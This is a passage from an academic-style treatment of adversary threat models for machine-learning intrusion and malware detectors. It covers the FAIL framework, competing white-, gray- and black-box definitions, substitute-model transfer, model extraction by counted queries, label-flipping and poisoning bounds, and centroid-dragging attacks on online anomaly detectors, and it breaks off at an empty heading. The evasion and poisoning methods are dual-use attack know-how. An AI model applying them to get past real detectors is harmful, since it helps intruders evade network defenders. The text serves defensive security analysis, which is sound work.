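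A hat in this notation doesn't show how good the stand-in is. The same $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ can mean 95% of the detector's training flows, captured by an eavesdropper, or ten-year-old traffic downloaded from a university website. The list also omits defenses. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) observes that researchers often assume the adversary knows at least the algorithm and the features, which means $f$ and $\mathcal{X}$ have no hats. Developers who keep their features secret will learn little from tests made on that assumption.

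### FAIL

Suciu and colleagues wanted a way to describe the cases between white-box and black-box. They had noticed that papers used "black-box" to mean different things. In one paper the adversary knew the full list of features, while in another it had only the raw data. Commercial products don't fit either label. A malware detector, for example, might use a well-known architecture, private training data and a mixture of public and undisclosed features.

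Their model, FAIL, describes an adversary along four dimensions:

- Features: the subset of features that the adversary can read.
- Algorithm: the learning algorithm that the adversary uses to prepare the attack, which may or may not be the victim's. Whether the parameters are secret also comes under this heading.
- Instances: the labeled training examples available to the adversary.
- Leverage: the subset of features that the adversary can change.

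In the triple $(I, O, B)$, the first three dimensions fall under information $I$, and leverage falls under operations $O$. Knowing about a feature is separate from being able to change it. Suppose the detector counts how many other machines in the office contacted the same outside server that day. An intruder who controls only one laptop may know about this feature but be unable to change it. Conversely, an intruder who slows the transfer changes the packet rate whether or not they know that the detector uses it.

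#### What each missing part cost

Suciu and colleagues then took knowledge away from simulated attackers, one dimension at a time, and measured how often the attacks still worked.

In one set of evasion experiments, the victim was a neural network that recognized handwritten digits with 98.95% accuracy. The attack changed the pixels that most influenced the network's answer. The attacker prepared each altered image on a substitute model, which the attacker trains to imitate the victim, and then tried it on the victim. The researchers ran 100 attacks in each of 11 settings.

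The other experiments used StingRay, a poisoning attack that the researchers designed. One target was Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear model with 545,333 features. A typical feature is whether the app asks for permission to edit the phone's contacts. To get a malicious app classified as harmless, the attacker takes apps that really are harmless, gives each one ten of the malicious app's features and gets them into the training set with the label "benign". After the developers retrain Drebin, it treats those features as weaker evidence that an app is malicious. The attacker could add at most 425 apps, about 0.5% of the training set, and the researchers simulated 1,717 attacks in each setting. They also ran StingRay against a neural network that classified photographs of animals and vehicles.

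| What the attacker lacked | Evasion, handwritten digits | Poisoning, Android apps | Poisoning, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 10–20% | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 21–29% | 62–69% |
| Control over some of the features | 4–80% | 32% | 70–78% |

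The evasion column gives success on the victim if the attacker launched every attempt. The poisoning columns count only attacks that also looked successful on the attacker's substitute.

Not knowing all the features lowered the attacker's success rate most in the digit and Android experiments. Against Drebin, an attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded 12% of the time, and one who knew 20% succeeded 3% of the time. An attacker who knew all the features but had only a tenth of the training data succeeded 27% of the time. Using the wrong algorithm, or the right one with the wrong settings, lowered the success rate least.

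A plausible explanation for the Drebin result is that a linear model adds up a weight for each feature, and StingRay can lower the weights only of features that the attacker knows about. If the malicious app has other suspicious features, their weights stay the same and can still push the total over the detection threshold. The attacker doesn't see this because the substitute model lacks those features too. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, 79% of the attacks worked on the substitute but only 3% worked on Drebin, so an attacker who relied on the substitute would greatly overestimate the attack's success.

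I would not read the table as a general ranking, though.

The amounts of knowledge withheld aren't comparable, since hiding 40% of the features may be a bigger loss to the attacker than a wrong setting in the algorithm. In the photograph experiments, no missing piece of knowledge made much difference. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could judge which images were similar almost as well with a different architecture, and that open-source architectures would help an adversary in any case. None of the models attacked was an intrusion detector.

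(The sizes of the losses in the digit experiments are also uncertain. The paper describes cropping a frame of 3 or 6 pixels from each image and says that this removed 32% and 62% of the features. The images measure 28 by 28 pixels, so a 3-pixel frame leaves 62% of them and a 6-pixel frame leaves 33%. The percentages therefore look like what the attacker kept.)

Leverage mattered most when the attacker controlled very little. In the digit experiments, attackers who could change 18% of the image succeeded 4% of the time, but those who could change 62% did as well as attackers with no restriction. Suciu and colleagues also attacked a system that predicts which organizations will suffer a data breach. Poisoning succeeded in 63% of cases in one scenario and 5% in another, where the attacker could influence fewer features.

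The paper concludes that keeping features secret is the most promising defense, at least for linear models like Drebin's. Security companies already do this to some extent. Secrecy is harder for a detector built on flow records, because the usual features are well known, and an open-source detector such as *ML Defender* publishes its own. A company could add a private feature, but the detector's security would then depend on nobody working out what the feature is.

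### White, gray and black boxes

Most papers call the adversary white-box, gray-box or black-box instead of listing the parts of its knowledge. These terms mean full, partial, and little or no knowledge of the model, but papers differ on where one category ends and the next begins.

Papernot and colleagues call an adversary white-box if it has some information about the model or its training data, even just a summary of the data. NIST reserves the term for an adversary with full knowledge, including the training data. The intruder with the stolen password is therefore white-box under the first definition and gray-box under NIST's. Papernot and colleagues have no gray-box category, and their black-box adversary knows nothing about the model and uses information about the setting or past inputs to find weaknesses. NIST's black-box adversary has minimal or no knowledge, though it may be able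 to query the model, and NIST calls any adversary between black-box and white-box gray-box.

Consider an eavesdropper who recorded traffic on one of the company's links throughout March. The operators happened to train the detector on March traffic from the whole network, so the recordings contain perhaps a third of the training data. The eavesdropper doesn't know the features, the algorithm or the parameters, and can't query the detector.

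By the definition in Papernot and colleagues' threat model, this eavesdropper is white-box, because partial training data is sufficient. By NIST's, the same person is gray-box. The other schemes give further answers:

| Scheme | Where the eavesdropper falls |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, threat model | White-box |
| Papernot and colleagues, table of known attacks | Closest to black-box with access to training data |
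| NIST | Gray-box |
| *Wild Patterns* | Zero-knowledge black-box, since all four components have hats |
| *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* | No access to the model; knowledge of data goes on a separate scale |
| FAIL | Some instances, few or no features, no leverage |

Papernot and colleagues appear in the table twice because their survey isn't consistent. For attacks on deployed models, they describe black-box access as the ability to query the model or collect a surrogate training set, but their table of attacks lists some adversaries with training data as black-box. NIST's wording varies too. Its chapter on evasion describes white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, without mentioning the training data, so under that wording the intruder with the stolen password is a white-box attacker after all.

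*SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (Oualha, 2025) defines a white-box adversary as one with full access to the model's internals and a black-box adversary as one that interacts with the model through an interface. Neither term applies to the eavesdropper, who has no such access and does not interact with the model.

The broad definition of white-box puts the eavesdropper, who would have to guess most of the system, in the same class as an insider who can compute every score exactly. The reason for grouping them is that any inside information might show an adversary where to look. If a vendor claims that its detector withstands "white-box attacks", though, the customer can't tell which of these adversaries the vendor tested against. NIST's definition avoids this problem, but its gray-box category is so broad that the term is not very informative. Either term is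 fine as shorthand if the threat model also lists which parts of the system the adversary knows.

The eavesdropper's recordings overlap the training data, but the eavesdropper may not know that. Someone who doesn't know when the operators trained the detector can't tell which month of recordings is useful. It still seems reasonable to count the recordings as training data, because knowing the month would only save the eavesdropper time. Without knowing it, they can train a substitute on each month's recordings, and one of the substitutes will do well.

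### How access turns into information

An adversary who lacks the parameters can often do without them by building a substitute model. In outline:

1. Collect inputs of the kind that the target judges.
2. Find out, or guess, how the target judges them.
3. Train a substitute on the results.
4. Search for an attack on the substitute, where every attempt is free and nobody is watching.
5. Use the attack on the target.

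The eavesdropper can carry out the first four steps with recordings alone. An anomaly detector needs no labels, so the eavesdropper can imitate one by computing some likely features, training a substitute on them and looking for a transfer speed that the substitute scores as normal. The last step requires someone who can send packets, such as the intruder with the laptop. Papernot and colleagues class access to training data alone as arguably the weakest attack on training, but it is enough to build a substitute and test inputs in advance.

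An adversary who can query the detector gets its judgments directly. *Wild Patterns* describes how the adversary can choose further queries to correct the substitute where it is wrong. Papernot and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2017, using only the labels the target returned.

#### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers when it is prepared on one model, the substitute, and also works on another, the target. This happens because models that learned the same task tend to rely on similar patterns. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two main factors, the target's intrinsic vulnerability and the substitute's complexity, and confirms their role in evasion and poisoning attacks on a range of linear and non-linear classifiers.

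A linear detector makes it possible to see how much an adversary loses by using a substitute. Suppose the detector computes

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $p$ is the probability of an attack. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. The adversary has a substitute with weights $\hat{w}$ and changes the flow by an amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the substitute's score fastest. On the real detector, the log-odds then fall by

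$$\varepsilon \,\lVert w \rVert \cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $\hat{w}$. The length $\lVert w \rVert$ depends only on the target: the longer it is, the more any given change moves the score. The cosine measures how well the substitute imitates the target, and equals 1 if the directions match.

In the running example, the intruder has to bring the score from 0.93 to below 0.9, so the log-odds must fall by 0.39, from 2.59 to 2.20. Suppose the two sets of weights have the same length and $\cos\varphi$ is 0.8. A change that only just succeeds on the substitute then lowers the detector's log-odds by 0.31, which leaves the score at 0.907, and the detector still raises an alarm. The intruder needs to change the flow by a quarter more than was enough on the substitute, which may only mean copying somewhat more slowly.

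Substitutes aren't always this good. In the digit experiments by Suciu and colleagues, an attacker with 70% of the training data succeeded 93% of the time on the substitute but only 18% on the victim. Earlier work on the same attack had reported success rates above 80% with limited knowledge. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier attackers' method of generating extra training data, which made their substitute more similar to the victim. One can say little more than that attacks often transfer without knowing how the adversary built the substitute.

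#### Copying the model itself

Sometimes an adversary can go further and recover the actual parameters, which is called model extraction or model stealing. For the linear detector above, this takes only school algebra. A detector with three features has four unknowns, the three weights and the constant $b$. Each query that returns a score gives one equation, because the adversary knows $x$ and can compute the log-odds from $p$. Four suitably different flows give four equations, and solving them gives the parameters exactly, apart from rounding. With 28 features, it takes 29 queries. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used equations of this kind in 2016 to copy models from commercial prediction services.

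Suppose the detector reveals only whether it raised an alarm. The adversary starts with one flow that triggers an alarm and one that doesn't, and tries a flow halfway between them. The adversary then keeps the half of the interval whose endpoints give different results, tries its midpoint, and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the crossing point to about a millionth of the original distance. In a model with three features, the alarm boundary is a plane, and three such points determine it, so finding it takes about 60 queries. With 28 features, it takes about 560. The adversary still doesn't know the individual scores, but needs only the boundary to evade the detector.

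These counts are for a linear model and an adversary who knows the features and can send exactly the required network traffic flows. A neural network has far more parameters and a curved boundary, so the same number of queries would give the adversary only an approximate substitute model. Attacks that work on the substitute might not transfer to the target.

Besides querying a model, an adversary may be able to get its parameters by reverse engineering an installed copy. Papernot and colleagues point out that this risk arises when companies compress models trained in data centers and install them on smartphones. A detector that a vendor ships inside a box to each customer is presumably vulnerable too, since anyone who can buy the box can take it apart.

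### What the threat model should say about information

Suppose a company's threat model says that outsiders don't know the parameters. If the company also lets outsiders submit flows and see the scores, and the detector is linear with three features, the statement stops being true after four queries. The adversary's information at the start, $I_0$, is therefore not enough to describe the threat. The defender also needs the set of things that the adversary could find out,

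$$I^{*} = \text{everything learnable from } I_0 \text{ using the operations in } O \text{ within budget } B.$$

Nobody can compute $I^{*}$ exactly for a realistic detector, since it depends on attacks that people haven't invented yet. But a defender can work out what known methods would yield, as with the 29 and 560 queries above, and can write down the adversary's limits. Unlike the label "black-box adversary", the statement "The adversary knows the features but not the parameters, and sees at most 100 alarm decisions between retrainings" is specific enough for an engineer to check against the system.

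Retraining makes some of the adversary's information out of date. An intruder who can risk ten test flows a day needs 56 days to locate the boundary of the linear detector with 28 features. If the operators retrain every 30 days, the boundary moves when the intruder is about halfway through. How much this helps the operators depends on how far the boundary moves. If April's traffic looks much like March's, the new parameters will be close to the old ones, and the intruder can start from the points already found and search a much smaller interval around each.

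## What the adversary can read, query and change

An intruder can learn where a detector's boundary lies by sending test flows, without opening the model file. How much adversaries can learn, and what damage they can then do, depends on the operations available to them. In the triple $(I, O, B)$, $O$ denotes these operations.

### Reading, querying and writing

Reading means obtaining the thing itself, such as a copy of the model file. Querying means submitting an input and observing a result the system computes from it. Writing means adding to something, editing it or deleting it. The table applies these operations to six parts of the detector.

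| Part | Read | Query | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Copy the past flows | Infer from the model's scores whether a certain flow was in the training set | Add flows, or edit and delete existing ones |
| Labels | See what analysts called each flow | Send a flow and see whether the analysts block it | Change "attack" to "benign" |
| Inputs | Record live traffic | Run packets through a copy of the flow meter and look at the features | Send, delay or drop packets, or set feature values directly |
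| Parameters | Copy the model file | Work them out from scores | Edit the model file |
| Code | Read the source | Run the program on test data | Alter the program or a library it uses |
| Outputs | See scores and alerts | Get the score of a chosen flow | Delete an alert |

Adversaries who can write to the outputs can delete an alert after the model raises it, so they don't need to make the model misclassify anything. Write access to the training code is nearly as useful. Papernot and colleagues call tampering with the learning algorithm "logic corruption" and regard anyone who can do it as very powerful, because that person controls the model.

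Adversaries usually query a model to get information, but queries can also do harm directly. An adversary with no inside knowledge can mount an energy-latency attack, which NIST classes as an attack on availability, by sending inputs that take the model an unusual amount of time or energy to process.

If the detector learns online, querying it can also change its training data. An intruder who sends 560 test flows to find the decision boundary may be adding them to the next training set, many of them close to the boundary, whether or not the intruder wants to move the boundary.

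Adversaries also differ in how they can change training data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, distinguish "write" permission from "append" permission. Anyone whose traffic the operators record for training can append to the training data, but editing or deleting existing data requires access to the stored recordings.

### Passive and active adversaries

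An adversary who only reads is passive, and one who also queries or writes is active. An eavesdropper with TCP dumps adds nothing to the traffic, so no detector that examines traffic can detect the eavesdropping. Active adversaries may leave traces, such as a thousand unusual requests in the scoring interface's log.

In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an extreme active adversary, and researchers use this model to prove properties of cryptographic protocols. The Dolev–Yao attacker can overhear, intercept and replay any message on the network and can make up new ones. Only cryptography limits this attacker, who can't guess a key or decrypt a message without the right one.

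On the office network, a Dolev–Yao attacker could hold back packets until the flow meter closes a record, drop other people's traffic, or send large uploads that seem to come from any machine. But controlling the network doesn't by itself let the attacker open a model file stored on a server.

Suppose the sensor sends its flow records to the detector over the same network, and the operators encrypt them. The attacker can't compose a false record, but can save the encrypted records from a quiet night and resend them during the theft in place of the current ones. To notice this, the detector must check that records are fresh, for example by using a serial number inside each one. The intruder with the laptop couldn't do any of this, because they can only send packets from one machine and can't intercept anyone else's.

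### Access and knowledge vary separately

Simplified, and with one example for each row, the table of known attacks in the 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues looks like this:

| Knowledge of the model | Access to inputs and outputs | Access to training data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Full | No | Changing the pixels of an image directly |
| White-box | Through the pipeline only | No | Wearing printed glasses frames that mislead a face recognition model |
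| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | No | Testing whether a record was in the training set |
| Black-box | Inputs only | Yes | Testing inputs on a substitute model before sending them |
| Black-box | Inputs only | No | Training a substitute on the target's answers |
| Black-box | Through the pipeline only | No | Showing a camera printouts of altered images |

(The fifth row is puzzling, because the survey's own text describes the attack in it as one that observes the model's outputs.)

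"Through the pipeline only" means that the adversary has to change something before it reaches the model, such as the object in front of the camera, and can't set the numbers that the model receives. This restriction appears with both kinds of knowledge, and one work in the table, by Kurakin and others, is in both pipeline rows. They printed altered images, photographed the printouts, and found that an object recognition model still misclassified the photographs.

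The same combinations occur with the intrusion detector. An insider who has read the model file but can act only by sending packets is a white-box adversary with access through the pipeline. A customer of the detector's vendor might know nothing about the model, yet have more direct access than the insider because they can submit rows of feature values to its scoring interface and get scores back.

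A more recent scheme comes from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalog of adversaries' tactics and techniques against AI systems. In version 2026.07, its tactic "AI Model Access" covers a range from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where the system collects its data. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS entries, counts four techniques under this tactic:

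- **Full access to the model.** For the detector, this means a copy of the model file. As a mitigation, PromptRiskDB lists not shipping the model to devices outside the company. It also cites a 2023 exercise in which researchers at Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries, which are stores of packaged software, exposed on the internet.
- **Access to an inference API.** The adversary can submit inputs to the model through an interface. According to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, this can serve to gather information, to check that an attack works, or to deliver it.
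- **Use of a product with a model inside.** MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* calls this indirect access and notes that logs or metadata may reveal details of the model. An intruder who sees the firewall cut a connection has learned something about the detector in this way.
- **Access to the physical environment.** The adversary can influence what the sensors pick up. For a network detector, the nearest equivalent is sending packets.

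MITRE calls these levels of access, but they involve different operations. Full access lets the adversary read the model, an API lets the adversary query it, and the physical environment lets the adversary change the model's inputs through the pipeline. Someone with the model file may be unable to send any packets on the network. MITRE allows for this by noting that an adversary may use several levels in one attack. Write access to training data isn't one of the four levels. ATLAS mentions poisoned training data under a different tactic, "Persistence", which covers ways of keeping a foothold in a system.

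### How much of the training data?

In poisoning, how much data the adversary can write matters as much as where they can write it. Under the worst-case bound $\beta \le \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, a learner can reach 90% accuracy ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) only if the adversary controls at most about 9% of the training data, or about 90,900 flows in a million.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that 10% of a network's traffic consists of a certain kind of upload. Two candidate models agree about everything else, but one classifies these uploads as benign and the other classifies them as attacks. The learner has to find out from the training data which model is right. The adversary replaces a share $\beta$ of the training flows with uploads that have the wrong label. Among the remaining flows, a share $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are uploads with the correct label. The two groups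 are the same size when

$$\beta = (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With a million flows, the learner then receives about 90,900 uploads labeled "benign" and about 90,900 labeled "attack". It can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the traffic. Collecting ten million flows wouldn't help, because the proportions would be the same.

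Strictly speaking, the adversary already wins at the limit, so the share has to stay below it. Getting close to the limit is also expensive for the learner. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of training examples the learner needs is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the adversary's share and the limit, and $d$ measures how flexible the class of possible models is. For an error rate of 10%, and ignoring constant factors, the first term is about 840 if the adversary controls 8% of the data and about 121,000 if the adversary controls 9%, as the formula in *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* implies.

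#### What the bound assumes

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li assume an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the correct model, the data distribution and the learning algorithm's internal state. The adversary can also replace both the features and the label of a training example.

The bound assumes that the learner has to succeed on any distribution of data, including an awkward one like the uploads in the example. On a particular network where attacks look very different from normal traffic, a detector might reach 90% accuracy with more than 9% of its training data corrupted. Staying below the bound does not guarantee accuracy either, since an adversary who controls 2% of the training flows may still ruin a badly designed detector.

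The basic model also assumes that the adversary controls a random selection of examples, each with probability $\beta$. This fits someone who has infected a random twentieth of the office laptops and controls the flows they produce, but not an insider with access to the stored recordings, who can look through all million flows and change the 50,000 that matter most.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a "malicious" adversary, which corrupts randomly selected examples, with a "nasty" one, which sees the whole data set before choosing which examples to corrupt. Being able to choose the examples makes little difference if the learner has unlimited time, because a brute-force search achieves an error proportional to the noise rate in both cases. It also makes essentially no difference for efficient algorithms that have to work on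 every distribution.

For efficient algorithms that need to work on only one known distribution, the choice can matter enormously. Blanc and colleagues show that for any ratio $r$, however large, there is a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve when the adversary corrupts a random share $\eta$, but on which no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy when the adversary chooses which $\eta/r$ share to corrupt. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

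Such a gap might never arise with real traffic, because Blanc and colleagues built the learning problems out of cryptographic components for their proof. They also found a large class of algorithms for which the gap is small. These algorithms ignore contradictions, so adding the same flow twice, once as "benign" and once as "attack", doesn't change their output. If an efficient algorithm of this class tolerates 10% random corruption, there is an efficient algorithm that tolerates almost 5% chosen corruption. Still, "the adversary controls 5% of the training data" doesn't fully describe write access unless the threat model also specifies who picks the 5%.

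#### Changing only the labels

Some adversaries can change labels but not flows, such as an intruder with the password of an analyst who sorts alerts. Papernot and colleagues report an experiment by Battista Biggio and others on support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. An adversary who flipped labels at random had to flip about 40% of them to degrade the classifier. Flipping about 30% did similar damage when the adversary started with points that the model had classified with confidence.

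In a training set of a million flows, an adversary who knows which labels to flip needs to flip 300,000 instead of 400,000. To find those labels, the adversary has to train a new model for every candidate change and measure its effect. The experiment covered only two-class problems, in which any flipped label is certain to be wrong.

The classifier could survive so many false labels despite the theoretical limit of 9% because that limit is for the worst possible adversary and distribution, while the experiment tried particular attacks on particular data. Random errors are also much easier to deal with than errors an adversary chooses. Blanc and colleagues recount that researchers can modify many efficient algorithms to learn as accurately as they like from randomly flipped labels, provided the rate of flipping stays some distance below one half, so even 40% random flips need not defeat a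 learner designed for them.

### Adding traffic to a detector that keeps learning

Kloft and Laskov worked out what an adversary can achieve with append permission alone. Their detector keeps a window of $n$ data points and computes their average, called the centroid. It accepts a new point as normal if the point lies within distance $r$ of the centroid, and raises an alarm otherwise. Each accepted point replaces an older one in the window and moves the centroid slightly.

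The adversary has an exploit that lies just outside the sphere of accepted points. To get it accepted, the adversary keeps sending points that lie barely inside the sphere, on the side toward the exploit. Each one drags the centroid in that direction, and the sphere moves with it. Let $D_i$ be the distance that the centroid has moved after $i$ points, measured in radii. If the adversary supplies all the traffic, each point moves the centroid by $r/n$, so

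$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}.$$

An exploit 0.18 radii outside the sphere needs 180 points if the window holds 1,000.

Earlier work by Nelson and Joseph was more encouraging for defenders. They studied a detector that never discards data, so each new point counts for less than the one before. Adding $i$ attack points to $n$ initial points moves the centroid by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. Starting from 1,000 points, moving it by five radii takes at least 147,000 attack points, compared with 5,000 for the detector with a window. The advantage almost disappears over short distances: moving the centroid by 0.18 radii takes at least 197 points instead of 180, and all 20 kinds of exploit that Kloft and Laskov measured lay within 0.18 radii of the sphere. A detector that keeps all its data also adapts poorly when normal traffic changes.

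#### Partial control

Now suppose that the adversary supplies only a share $\nu$ of the traffic and other people supply the rest. Their points lie, on average, at the original center, so they pull the centroid back. The expected displacement changes with each new point as follows:

$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)}{n}.$$

The adversary's push, $\nu$, is always the same size. The pull of the legitimate traffic, $(1-\nu)E(D_i)$, grows as the centroid moves away. Once the two are equal, the centroid stops moving, on average. Therefore, for all $i$,

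$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of the adversary's traffic to everyone else's. An adversary with 5% of the traffic can move the centroid by only 0.053 radii on average, even after years of trying. The nearest of the 20 exploits was 0.058 radii away.

Solving for $\nu$ shows that an adversary needs a share of $D/(1+D)$ to move the centroid by $D$. This has the same form as the Kearns–Li limit because in both cases the adversary's share has to balance the effect of the honest data. For the 20 exploits, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, which the paper's text rounds loosely to "from 5 to 20 percent". On a website with a million legitimate requests a day, the most demanding exploit would require 179,000 more, which might be hard to send unnoticed. In a simulation with this exploit, the attack failed when the adversary had 14% of the traffic and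 succeeded at 16%, as the formula predicts.

An adversary who controls enough of the traffic to succeed still has to send more points than one with full control. If the adversary sends 16% of the traffic and the window holds 1,000 points, the full version of the formula in Kloft and Laskov implies that about 3,340 points have to arrive before the detector accepts the exploit. The adversary sends about 535 of them, compared with 179 under full control.

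The formula assumes that the detector accepts every legitimate point. In reality, some legitimate points fall outside the sphere as it moves, and then they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the detector stop learning if its false positive rate exceeds some limit $\alpha$. The bound becomes

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With 5% of the traffic and a 0.5% limit on false positives, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053. The nearest exploit is at roughly that distance, so a defender relying on this bound would have no margin left against it.

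Kloft and Laskov assume throughout that the adversary knows the algorithm, the training data and the current centroid. They consider this realistic because someone who records traffic bound for the same server gets nearly the same data as the detector. An adversary who had to guess the centroid could do no better, so the same upper bound applies. An adversary with append permission and complete knowledge is certain to succeed when controlling all of the traffic and almost certain to fail when controlling 5% of it.

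### From feature values to packets

So far, the adversary has been able to put a data point wherever it is most useful. In practice, a network intruder can only send packets. Researchers use "problem space" for the real objects, here the packets, and "feature space" for the numbers the model receives. An adversary with write access to packets usually has less control over the model's input than one with write access to the feature values.

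The stolen files in the running example total 12 million bytes, which the laptop sends in 10,000 packets over 40 seconds. If the intruder has read the model and found that flows with 100 bytes per packet get low scores, someone who could write to the feature row would change the bytes per packet from 1,200 to 100 and leave the other values alone. The intruder with the laptop would have to divide the same files among 120,000 packets (or more, because every packet needs its own header). If the transfer still took 40 seconds, the rate would rise from 250 packets per second to 3,000, which might trigger an alarm by itself. Keeping the rate at 250 would instead increase the duration to eight minutes.

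Let $z$ be the original traffic, $T(z)$ all the traffic that the intruder could send instead and that would still deliver the files, and $\varphi$ the computation that turns traffic into features. The intruder has to find some

$$z' \in T(z) \quad \text{with} \quad h_\theta(\varphi(z')) < 0.9.$$

An adversary who can write feature values directly may choose any row $x$ with $h_\theta(x) < 0.9$, even if no traffic could produce it. In *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) point out that most surveys of adversarial attacks deal with images, which don't have the complex dependencies found between network features. Research on network detectors often leaves adversarial attacks out of its threat models, and they think this is because the dependencies are hard to respect.

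#### What the constraints cost an attacker

Kloft and Laskov met these difficulties when they tried their poisoning attack on real web requests. Their features counted how often each sequence of three bytes occurs in a request. There are $256^3$, or nearly 17 million, such sequences, and they overlap, so "abc" is normally followed by a sequence that starts with "bc". Many combinations of counts therefore don't correspond to any possible request. Finding the request that comes closest to a desired set of counts is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always works.

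They got around this by joining pieces of real requests in suitable proportions. The resulting requests were long, which made them conspicuous. Each one also had to be valid and preferably not cause a server error. The poisonous content therefore went in the body of a GET request, which doesn't need one, because servers are supposed to ignore it there.

The attack still worked under the problem-space constraints. Under full control, starting from 250 training points, the adversary had to overwrite at most 35% of that number to get each of 20 exploits accepted. But the centroid moved only about half as fast as the theory predicts for a simple window, so the constraints probably doubled the adversary's work. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower movement to the approximations needed to produce real requests.

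Other attackers have poisoned a system through its ordinary input. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Perdisci and others on Polygraph, a program that generates signatures for recognizing computer worms. The attackers had no access to the processed training data. They made the worm send extra, noisy traffic, and Polygraph built its signatures from features of the noise instead of the parts of the worm that stay the same.

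If a detector withstands a test in which the adversary can set its feature values freely, it also withstands an adversary who can change them only by sending packets. But if it fails the test, the feature values that evaded detection may be impossible to produce with packets, so the result can exaggerate the danger from an intruder on the network.

A test that edits one row at a time can also miss attacks. An intruder who pauses for 31 seconds between bursts turns one flow into twenty. Editing the values in a single row cannot reproduce this, because the flow meter sets the number of rows before the model receives any.

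## When one adversary is stronger than another

A company can test against an adversary who can set feature values and draw conclusions about one who can only send packets, but only if the first adversary is at least as strong as the second. Papernot and colleagues describe stronger and weaker adversaries as having "more or less access to the system and its data", which doesn't help to compare two adversaries who have access to different things.

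### Covering another adversary

A stricter definition uses the triple of information, operations and budget. Adversary $A = (I, O, B)$ covers adversary $A' = (I', O', B')$ if

$$I' \subseteq I, \qquad O' \subseteq O \qquad \text{and} \qquad B' \le B.$$

If the budget has several parts, such as 100 queries and one night, one adversary covers another only if every part of its budget is at least as large. An adversary is at least as strong as any adversary it covers, and strictly stronger if the other does not also cover it. The intruder with the laptop becomes strictly stronger by stealing the engineer's password, because the theft adds an operation and removes none.

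Poturalski, Papadimitratos and Hubaux (2008), in *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks*, study how wireless devices can find out which other devices are within direct range while an adversary relays messages to make unconnected devices appear connected. They define one adversary as at least as strong as another if it can produce every sequence of events that the other can, whatever the protocol and wherever the devices are. They also treat a directional transmission over 360 degrees as equivalent to a broadcast in all directions. Otherwise, the definition couldn't rank an adversary who only broadcasts below one who only uses a directional antenna, because the model treats the two kinds of transmission as different events.

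An insider with a copy of the model file may have no login for the scoring interface, but can compute any score on a private machine. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) accounts for this in its definition of dominance for attacks on image classifiers. One source of information dominates another if an efficient program can compute the second source's output from the first's. Parameters dominate scores because anyone with the parameters can run the model, and scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score.

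A private copy of the detector doesn't reproduce every effect of a query. If the detector learns online, a real query may also enter its training data, but an input scored on the copy does not. Similarly, an adversary who can edit feature values must also be able to change the number of rows to do everything a packet sender can.

### The copying argument

Let $V(A)$ be the best chance of success that an adversary $A$ can achieve against a given detector, using any plan that chooses actions based on what $A$ learns. The chance of success is averaged over whatever $A$ doesn't know.

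Suppose that training is equally likely to produce a detector that misses only fast transfers or one that misses only slow transfers. An intruder who can't see the model has to pick a speed and succeeds half the time. An intruder who can read the model follows the rule "look, then choose" and always succeeds. (Without the average, "go slow" would count as a perfect plan for the ignorant intruder whenever the detector happened to miss slow transfers, and reading the model would appear to have no value.)

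If $A$ covers $A'$, then $V(A) \ge V(A')$. The argument runs as follows:

1. $A$ has all the information, operations and budget that any plan of $A'$ uses.
2. $A$ can leave everything else unused, at no cost.
3. The detector and its operators respond to a plan in the same way whoever carries it out.
4. So $A$ can copy any plan of $A'$ and have the same chance of success.
5. $V(A)$ is the best chance over all plans open to $A$, including the copied ones, so it is at least $V(A')$.

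In the example, the intruder who can read the model could still ignore it, go slow and succeed half the time.

Poturalski and colleagues prove that protocols relying only on timing can't solve their problem even against the weakest adversaries they consider, if those adversaries relay messages quickly enough. They also prove that one such protocol works against the strongest adversary if relaying is slower than a threshold. Because the adversaries are ordered by strength, both results apply to every adversary in between. For radios with a range of 100 meters, the threshold is about 333 nanoseconds, and other researchers had already reported a relay that took 40 nanoseconds.

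### When copying fails

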